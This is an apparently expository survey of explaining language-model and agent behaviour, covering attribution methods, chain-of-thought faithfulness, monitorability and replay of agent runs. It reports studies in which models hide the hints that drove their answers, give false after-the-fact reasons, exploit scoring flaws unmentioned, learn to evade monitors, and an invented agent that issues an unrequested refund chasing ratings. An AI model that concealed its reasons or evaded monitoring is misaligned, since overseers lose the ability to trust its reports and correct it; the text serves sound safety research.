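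There is little evidence so far about whether real language models are stable. Liaw and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 12 short passages and asked it what colour a coating turns when heated. They directly tested the passage that contained the answer and sketched the effects of the others. The higher terms shrank over the four orders they measured. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that deleting the 12 passages one by one might have been faster.

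Even exact leave-one-out scores can be misleading. If two documents both contain the answer, deleting only one has little effect, so both score close to 0, as the steady job and savings did under drop-and-refit. ContextCite is less prone to this problem because it deletes both documents in about a quarter of its runs.

### Random answers and Shapley values

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the system usually picks each token at random according to its probability. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects Shapley values when the number to explain comes from newly generated text.

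Suppose there are two documents, A and B. The Shapley formula takes the model's output when it is given only A, adds half of it to A's share and subtracts half of it from B's. These halves cancel out in the sum of the shares if the output is the same both times. If the program runs the model twice and gets 0.6 and then 0.4, the sum differs by 0.1 from the amount to be explained. Saving the first output and reusing it prevents this error and requires fewer model runs.

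| Method | Shares add up | Equal contributions get equal shares | No contribution gets no share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new output each time | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, saved outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

The sliding window takes less computation because it varies only a few neighbouring parts of the prompt at a time. The guarantees in the last two columns are weaker than they look because they apply only to the outputs that the program observes. An irrelevant document gets exactly 0 only if adding it never changes any output, which will rarely happen with random text.

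Saving outputs also doesn't make them less random. Clearing them and starting again may give different shares, much as two runs of SHAP gave Alice different reasons for her refusal. Averaging several answers for each set of documents reduces the variation but requires generating more answers. A program with access to the probability of a fixed answer avoids most of the problem, since that probability doesn't depend on which tokens the system picks.

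### A faithfulness test that random scores could win

Researchers also need a way to tell which attributions of generated text are faithful. One test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and checks how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the original ones. This avoids an abrupt cut-off between important and unimportant words. But *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out that methods with higher average scores keep more words, which improves their test results whether or not those words are the important ones.

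On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores also got a higher test result, 0.132 compared with 0.089, though higher is supposed to mean more faithful.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, which they choose so that each method keeps the same share π of the words:

average of sᵢ^α = π

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of words on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70%. The ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for many values of π and combine the results.

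After this correction, random scores came last on average for both language models that Huang and Chan tested. In a companion test that removes high-scoring words instead of keeping them, random scores still beat at least two established methods on each model. On one dataset they plotted, methods generally did better than random scores only when π was above about one half. They suggest that the model may need more context to do the task at all, or that the methods may put the top words in the wrong order. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on the removal test, but no method was clearly best at choosing which words to keep.

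### Attribution through written reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought, part of the prompt may affect the answer only through an earlier step. Suppose a maths problem gives a price and a quantity, and the model first writes the total cost, then uses it to work out the change from a banknote. If the written total is held fixed, deleting the price may hardly affect the final line, so the price gets a low score.

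*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE. CAGE first scores how much each sentence depends on every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote. It replaces negative scores with 0 and scales the rest so that the scores for each sentence's dependence on earlier ones add up to 1. To find how much a prompt sentence influenced the answer, it then multiplies the scores along each path from that sentence to the answer and adds the products.

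In a made-up example, 0.7 of the final line's score comes from the reasoning step, 0.1 from the price and 0.2 from the banknote. Of the reasoning step's own score, 0.9 comes from the price and 0.1 from the banknote. Adding the direct and indirect contributions gives the price a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the banknote a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. The banknote would have ranked above the price if only the direct scores had been counted.

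Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five existing attribution methods and tested them on four small language models. One test used maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in and measured the share of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair portion of the score. CAGE improved this in 17 of 20 comparisons. For a method that masks one sentence at a time, the share rose from 0.26 to 0.44 on Llama 3 8B, so more than half of the relevant sentences still got too much or too little of the score. The irrelevant sentences were all "Unrelated sentence.", which is probably easier to ignore than a misleading number. CAGE also did better in all 80 comparisons that deleted the highest-scoring prompt sentences first, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the maths problems.

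Setting negative scores to 0 keeps the calculation stable, but it hides sentences that pushed the model away from its answer. The scaling also makes every answer's scores add up to 1 across the prompt, even if the answer came mostly from what the model learned in training.

### Knowledge in the weights and computation inside the model

If a user asks a model for the capital of France, the documents in the prompt may have no effect on its reply. ContextCite should then give every source a score near 0, which suggests that the model relied on its training. The scores cannot show which training texts the answer came from, where the network stores the fact, or whether the fact is true.

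Prompt attribution also leaves out the computation between prompt and answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, scores for the prompt would presumably have highlighted the two numbers, but they would not have shown the two parallel paths that produced the sum.

Researchers study such paths by scoring parts of the network instead of parts of the prompt. The simplest way is to treat internal components as features and switch them off. Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to do this with the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered multiple-choice questions. Because ProxySPEX accounted for interactions between heads, it could remove more heads than a lasso could. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers.

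Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude adds numbers. They first used a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to extract internal features that a person can often name. The graph links prompt tokens to features, features to one another, and features to the output. Each link has a score for how much its starting point directly contributes to its endpoint. Researchers then suppress or strengthen a feature to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Walker and Ewetz also call their graph an attribution graph, but it links only pieces of text.

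Other tools show less than a full graph. The Jacobian lens uses averaged gradients to read out concepts represented in a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that groups similar internal states, averages each group separately and gives little weight to the noisy ones. They found that it revealed the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they present the work as preliminary.

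Some leading research teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

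Lindsey attributes the change to the needs of current safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of its mistakes. That makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Some AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what these AI systems were representing internally when they acted.

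## A language model's explanation of itself

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer in one sentence, without access to the model's internals. If a bank's model recommends refusing an applicant, a loan officer can ask it for a reason. The officer can also read the chain of thought that preceded the recommendation, or ask the model to list and score the features that mattered most.

The way a language model works does not guarantee that any of this text is faithful. When the officer asks for a reason, the model continues a text that already contains the recommendation. It can draw on its internal states from earlier in the text, which may contain some information about the real reason, but it can also produce a reason that lenders usually give.

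A chain of thought becomes part of the input for the recommendation, so it can affect the result. But the model can draw on the whole prompt at every step, so a detail in the file can change the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning. The model generates feature scores the same way it generates other text, though the list may look like SHAP output. Unless the model can run tests on altered inputs, it writes "income: 0.4" without measuring how income affected the recommendation.

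If a stated reason is faithful, changing that factor should change the answer, and changing a factor the explanation leaves out should not. For the loan applicant with low debt and no steady job, "no steady job" passes both tests and "no savings" fails both, because only a steady job would change the decision. The first test is too strict for an applicant who lacks both a steady job and low debt, because changing either one alone would not change the decision. A tester has to change both together.

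### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can apply the second test to a language model by adding a factor to the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons. Only one of 426 explanations for biased answers mentioned the cue. *Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites this count.

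Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested two of them by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer. When training led a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, its chain of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

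Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three others presented it as part of the question's metadata, as what the automatic grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The last moved the wrong answer to position A.

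The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought relied on the hint in 69.7% of these runs. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords from the hints. The table gives percentages for eight of the models. For the other four, the judge's figure was between 56% and 63%.

| Model | Reasoning relies on hint (judge) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
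|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but they do not show that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have used a looser standard, and the company that ran the model may have updated it.

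The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the professor's hint, a method based mainly on keywords gave an acknowledgment rate of 97.3%, while the judge gave 53.9%. The reasoning therefore nearly always mentioned the professor, but often did not present the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer, so a reader would not learn that the hint had influenced it. Some answers may also have changed for unrelated reasons, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

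The judge's figure depended heavily on the kind of hint. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but 35.5% for the model's supposed earlier answer. The size of the model had little effect.

Young interprets the gap between the last two columns as a sign that models suppress in their answers what they acknowledge in their reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to say what influenced them. Either way, someone who saw only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would not have learned about the hints.

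### Reasons given after the answer

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause of a model's answer in its chain of thought. They used 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to avoid that item. The sentence gave either a mild justification, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, or an extreme one, that the model hated humans. The model then continued the reasoning as if it had written the sentence itself. They then asked the model directly why the item was missing.

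| Model | Still listed the item, mild / extreme | Gave the planted reason, mild / extreme |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% / 26.4% | 35.3% / 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% / 8.1% | 70.9% / 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% / 7.8% | 14.2% / 1.0% |

Without the planted sentence, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the written reasoning affected the answer. But when the researchers asked why the item was left out, the models usually gave a different reason, such as covering a range of scientific fields.

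The figures in the last column may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question in every run with a planted sentence, including those in which the model had listed the item. That could matter for DeepSeek-R1, but it cannot explain the 1% from Qwen3-8B, which usually left the item out. Hao and colleagues also found that internal patterns associated with deception and flattery were strongly active while the models gave these false reasons. This is weaker evidence, because a pattern labelled "deception" may also represent other things.

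A loan officer who has both the chain of thought and a later explanation should therefore trust the chain of thought more, even though it may leave out factors that affected the model's answer.

### Stated features and measured ones

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, compared what language models wrote about loan features with the models' own SHAP values. Using records of about 396,000 LendingClub loans, with 21 features each, they asked three small language models for the probability that a borrower would repay. In separate prompts, they asked the models whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They calculated SHAP values on a sample of 250 loans, both for the language models and for a tree ensemble trained on LendingClub's data.

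The tree ensemble predicted repayment best, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows how much each model relied on some of the features, according to SHAP.

| Feature | Tree ensemble | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit grade (A to G) | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
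| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Debt compared with income | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

The difference in the first two rows matters less than it seems, because a sub-grade such as B3 already includes the grade. The difference in the last row is clearer. The tree ensemble had learned from past loans that loan length helps predict repayment, while the language models made little or no use of it.

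According to all three language models' explanations, more debt relative to income makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen matched this, but high debt seemed to raise Gemma's predicted chance of repayment. For the sub-grade, all three models' explanations matched their SHAP values. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that self-explanations often don't match SHAP values, but of the six comparisons they describe in detail, only Gemma's on debt is a clear mismatch.

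The five matches are weak evidence that the models can report how they make their predictions. It is common knowledge in lending that debt makes repayment less likely, and a language model can repeat this without examining its own predictions. The SHAP values are also uncertain. To save computation, AlMarri and colleagues used five typical borrowers as the background and only four random feature orders per loan. Hwang and colleagues had found that replacing the full background with typical cases could change which feature ranked first.

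A language model might produce better scores if it could run experiments. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, but they asked it to explain another network instead of itself, one that judged whether medical studies had used rigorous methods. GPT-4o could mask any words in a text and see how the network's output changed. The researchers told it to mask each token separately, try 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten further rounds, and then score every token.

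Zhou and colleagues tested the scores on 200 texts by masking the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the network's probability moved in the expected direction. The average shift was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, but only 0.025 to 0.029 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores barely correlated with those of the other two methods, and it cost more to run.

GPT-4o apparently did poorly because it had difficulty turning hundreds of measurements into about 400 scores per text. It had defined importance sensibly in almost every case, as the change in probability after masking. The usual bias of deletion tests does not explain the poor result, because GPT-4o's method was also based on deletion. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do much better if it wrote a short program to calculate the scores. A person could then check the program that produced them.

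### Predicting what a model will do

The hint experiments test for one missing factor, so an explanation can look worthless even if it describes everything else correctly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of cases and asked for a yes/no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted the decision for a real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

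gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it adds 6 of the 20 points still available, a gain of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision helped less, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack.

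The explanations still left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected, and 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It did not swerve, citing a principle of not intervening, but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

Unlike that example, most of the misleading explanations did not suggest a concealed preference. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more likely to mislead if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues think the models mainly had trouble putting into words how they used the most relevant features.

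In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that both people and language models got better at predicting a model's answers to yes/no questions after reading its explanation. Reasons given after the answer helped about as much as chains of thought. When a weaker language model made the predictions, later reasons raised accuracy by 31.5 percentage points and chains of thought raised it by 30.2. With a stronger model, the gains were 15.6 and 14.9 points. The gains depended heavily on how the researchers had reworded the questions, and the explanations came from older models such as GPT-4.

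These findings are compatible with the hint experiments, because a model can describe its main criteria well enough for people to predict ordinary cases and still leave out an unusual influence. A description of the main criteria may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model, but an applicant whose refusal depended on an unusual influence needs to know what it was.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning

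A chain of thought should be more informative when the model cannot solve the problem without it. If the model needs the text to keep track of intermediate results, those results have to appear there in some form. The text may instead justify an answer the model had already computed if it could have answered immediately. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that longer reasoning generally revealed more about a model's behaviour, and that monitoring this reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

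Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because reasoning can omit some factors and still reveal the one the observer is looking for.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even when the model needs that reasoning to complete its task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports failures at three levels of necessity in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. This could happen if a model assessing loan applications had to write out its sums but not its reason for treating one applicant's income as less reliable than another's.

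Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier text))

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining, meaning they gave the correct tokens higher probabilities, were better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Later stages of training could make models better at controlling what appears in their reasoning when asked. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

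draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. Since developers lower perplexity in order to make models more capable, they are unlikely to stop.

GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, can complete tasks that would take a person many minutes without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of task it completes half the time this way at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, though the figure is rough because the model did so well on the available tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports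 that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. The UK's AI Security Institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

A model that does not reason in readable text can still leave some evidence of its reasons. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Their ability to detect when a model relied on a hint depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. A bank that runs its own model could examine those internals, but a customer of a closed model could not.

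### Training models to explain themselves better

Developers could reward a model whenever another program judges its reasoning to be honest, but this might teach it to write reasoning that satisfies the judge. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that needs no judge. It rewards chains of thought that carry information about the model's own output, using a quantity called mutual information. For a single answer, the calculation is

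information = log [ P(answer | question, reasoning) / P(answer | question) ]

and mutual information is the average over many answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.3 without the reasoning and 0.9 with it, the reasoning carries log 3, or about 1.1 units.

The researchers first tried this on models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because training had shortened it or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in every case. In their full paper, they report that the method also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. On three benchmarks, monitors got better at predicting unsafe behaviour from the chain of thought.

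This quantity would also be high if the reasoning only stated the answer in advance. The improvement on safety benchmarks suggests that the training did more than that, but it does not show that the models would mention a hint or an applicant's postcode.

A simpler option is to ask the model follow-up questions. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that this can make a model easier to monitor if the monitor also reads the reasoning the model writes while answering. In the experiment with Einstein, by contrast, the researchers judged only what the model told the user.

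### Whether language models can meet financial rules

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that no current method can provide the explanations that financial rules require when the decision comes from a language model. They examine rules and guidance from the EU, the United States, the UK, Singapore, Hong Kong and the Bank for International Settlements, and reject each kind of explanation in turn:

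1. Exact SHAP values for a text of F tokens can require 2^F combinations, which is impossible for a text of any length.
2. LIME can rank the features of the same input differently each time.
3. Chains of thought leave out real influences, as the count of 1 in 426 shows.

They call current practice "regulatory compliance theater" and want either a fundamental advance in interpretability or limits on how financial firms use these models.

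Their first point is correct, but lenders don't need exact values for every token. AlMarri and colleagues treated each of the 21 loan features as one unit and needed about 440 model runs per loan. Their estimates were rough, so an applicant might get different reasons on another run, as with LIME. The count of 1 in 426 comes from 2023, and Young's models did far better. Still, if loan decisions resemble the hint experiments, a model's explanations would leave out the decisive factor in three cases out of ten, and a bank could hardly defend using them.

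Guo and colleagues consider six counterarguments, including hybrid architectures and outcome-based regulation. In a hybrid, a language model could extract facts such as income and debt from an applicant's documents, and a transparent model could then decide whether to lend. The applicant could check the facts against the documents, and the bank could state the rule it applied. This is a strong answer for ordinary lending, where AlMarri and colleagues found that language models predicted repayment less accurately than a tree ensemble anyway. But anyone who gives this answer accepts much of Guo and colleagues' argument, because the language model no longer makes the decision.

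Under outcome-based regulation, authorities would examine results, such as error rates for different groups of loan applicants, instead of explanations. This could reveal discrimination that doesn't appear in any chain of thought. But these results would not explain why a bank refused a particular applicant, and EU and US laws on credit decisions require that explanation.

But these laws don't require SHAP values or a chain of thought. A bank could treat the model's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. If the stated reason is the missing job, the bank can run the same file again with a steady job, several times because the output may vary, and then change the facts that the model did not mention. If the reason passes, the test results justify giving it to the applicant, whether or not the model had access to its own decision process. The test covers only the facts that someone thinks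 to change, and in a file of several hundred sentences, they may miss the one that mattered.

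## Explaining the actions of an AI agent

Changing one fact and running the model again is harder with an AI agent, because each of its actions affects what it reads next. The thing to explain is then the whole trajectory, which Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s stands for the agent's state, including its notes, a for an action and o for an observation.

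Suppose an airline's agent has to move a passenger to a Friday flight. The passenger must reach Vienna by 3 pm and wants the cheapest flight that arrives in time.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | reads the request, opens the booking | – |
| 3 | searches Friday's flights | A lands at 1:40 PM and costs €90 extra; B lands at 9:10 PM and costs €20 extra. The agent notes that B lands at 9:10 in the morning |
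| 4–7 | checks seats, baggage, fare rules and payment | no problems |
| 8 | asks the passenger to approve B as the cheapest flight that arrives in time | the passenger agrees |
| 9 | books B | the passenger will arrive six hours late |

Context attribution at step 9 would probably give the highest scores to the agent's note and the passenger's approval, which would be correct because both led to the booking. But the search result would score low as long as the agent could use the note instead, and no score would show that the note contradicts the result. Scoring the words of the passenger's request would help even less, because the agent was following that request.

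People who ask why the agent booked flight B may want to know different things. Some may want to know why it took that action at that point. It booked B because B looked like the cheapest flight that met the deadline and the passenger had agreed to it. Others may want to know which step caused the failure, which was step 3. They may also want to know what goal the agent was pursuing. It seems to have been pursuing the passenger's goal, but an agent trained to close requests quickly could have taken the same nine steps.

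### Diagnosing failures from the log

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with diagnosis from logs. They began with an ordinary prediction task, classifying job adverts as IT or non-IT, and measured how stable the ranking of important words was under small changes to the input. The rank correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.61 for a small neural network. A high correlation doesn't show that the ranking is faithful to the model, since a method that always gave the same ranking would score 1.

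They then studied agents on two benchmarks: 50 simulated customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. GPT-5 read the log of each run without seeing whether the run had succeeded, and flagged violations of six rules. The table shows how often it flagged violations of each rule on the airline tasks.

| Violation | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
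| Actions do not fit the goal | 63% | 42% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Inconsistent tracking of state | 53% | 19% |
| Tool called incorrectly | 32% | 45% |
| Wrong tool chosen | 26% | 29% |
| Plan not followed | 21% | 13% |

Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs flagged for it succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without the flag. The agent's note about flight B would be an example of inconsistent state tracking.

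This result rests on a small number of runs. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. If the flag were unrelated to the outcome, a gap this large would still appear about 3% of the time, and the researchers compared six flags. On AssistantBench, the flag was slightly less common in failed runs (45%) than in successful ones (50%), but only two runs succeeded there. The researchers also call wrong tool choice a "hard blocker" on AssistantBench, because the judge flagged it in 48% of failures and neither success. A flag unrelated to success would be absent from both successful runs more than a quarter of the time.

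Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in trajectories, while logs can. To test attribution, they trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags and calculated SHAP values for it. Goal fit had the highest value (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct tool calls (both 0.42). This test could not have found a faulty step, because the flags don't record when anything happened. The SHAP values explain the logistic regression rather than the agent, so they show little about what attribution could reveal at step 3 or step 9.

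The evidence for logs is also indirect. The researchers did not compare the judge's diagnoses with failures whose cause was already known, and they acknowledge that their results are mainly correlational. A difficult task could lead the agent both to write confused notes and to fail, and the judge may sometimes have guessed from the log that a run had failed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can tell a cause from something that merely accompanies it just by reading a finished log. The log of the rebooking run contains the wrong arrival time, but it doesn't show whether the model overlooked "PM" or favoured B because of its price.

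### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Chaduvula and colleagues accept that LIME or SHAP can be informative about a single step if the explanation also lists the actions available to the agent and the state it was in. Suppose that at step 9 the agent could book B, book A or ask the passenger again, with these invented probabilities:

| History the model sees | Book B | Book A | Ask again |
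|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| without the note on B's arrival | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| without the passenger's approval | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.816 |

The explanation for an action depends on the alternative we compare it with. To explain why the agent booked B instead of A, we can measure how much each deletion lowers log[P(book B)/P(book A)]. Deleting the note lowers it from 3.8 to −0.7, a score of 4.5, while deleting the approval leaves it unchanged. To explain why the agent booked B instead of asking again, we replace P(book A) with P(ask again). The note then scores 1.3 and the approval 3.9.

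*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which parts of an agent's history explain the aspect of an action that an auditor asks about. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, the decision to cancel may rest on the airline's policy, while the reservation number comes from the customer's message. The method constructs an alternative action that lacks whatever the auditor asked about, then uses gradients in small open models to find the parts of the history that favour the real action over the alternative. It picked the correct source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for the best large model prompted directly. Because the method needs only the log, it works for agents built on closed models, but it traces sources in the visible history and not the acting model's own computation.

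Attribution can also give clues about goals. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one part at a time and record how much each part raises the probability of the final action:

gain of part i = log P(action | parts 1 to i) − log P(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

In the researchers' example, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund that nobody requested. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds received high ratings. The method considers information in only one order, so a part that repeats earlier information gets little credit. The researchers demonstrated it on only eight cases, which they constructed themselves.

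The memory suggests that the agent was pursuing good ratings, but the agent may simply have repeated what it did last time. A developer could test which explanation is right by keeping the earlier refund in memory but giving it a low rating, then running the agent again.

### Replaying the rebooking run

A replay restores an agent's run to a chosen step, changes one thing, and lets the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can replace an observation, force a different action, edit the history, swap the model, or rerun the same model at that step.

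A developer could restore the rebooking run to the point where the search result arrives and change "9:10 PM" to "21:10", which is the same time in a format that is harder to misread. The model's choices are partly random, so the developer runs this 20 times, along with 20 replays in which nothing changes. The developer then does the same from step 8, this time correcting the agent's note. The results below are invented.

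| Replay starts from | Change | Flight A booked |
|---|---|---|
| search result at step 3 | none | 4 of 20 |
| search result at step 3 | time shown as 21:10 | 18 of 20 |
| just before step 8 | none | 0 of 20 |
| just before step 8 | note corrected to 21:10 | 19 of 20 |

Changing the time format raises the success rate from 20% to 90%, which is good evidence that the format contributed to the failure. The unchanged replays are essential because an agent that already gets the booking right 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five reruns, and a developer could credit that success to a change that did nothing.

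Correcting the note at step 8 has an even larger effect, 95 points, although the mistake occurred five steps earlier. Correcting a later step can therefore work better than correcting the original mistake.

Rerunning the agent from an early step also gives it new chances at every later step. Replaying the run from step 2 without changes would sometimes lead to success, even though step 2 was harmless, because the agent would read the search result again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. *SearchAuditor* (2026) instead tells its judge to choose the step where the wrong path was set, "not the last chance to fix it". Both rules select step 3 here. If the agent sometimes reopened the search result before asking for approval, Shah's rule would select step 8.

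Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together, such as a misreading and a skipped check. For these, Shah uses Shapley values, calculated for the agent's steps instead of for features. In an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method assigned those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about 0. Shah validated the software only on artificial runs like this one.

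### Stored state, fixed tools and randomness

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for replaying an agent's run. To make replay possible, the system stores the task, the starting state, the settings, and every request to a model or tool with its response, in order. During a replay, it returns the stored responses up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the original, and then lets the agent run live.

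From that point on, the tools must behave as they did in the original run. A developer can't replay step 9 on the airline's real system without booking another seat, and by then flight A may be full. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered the first time. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

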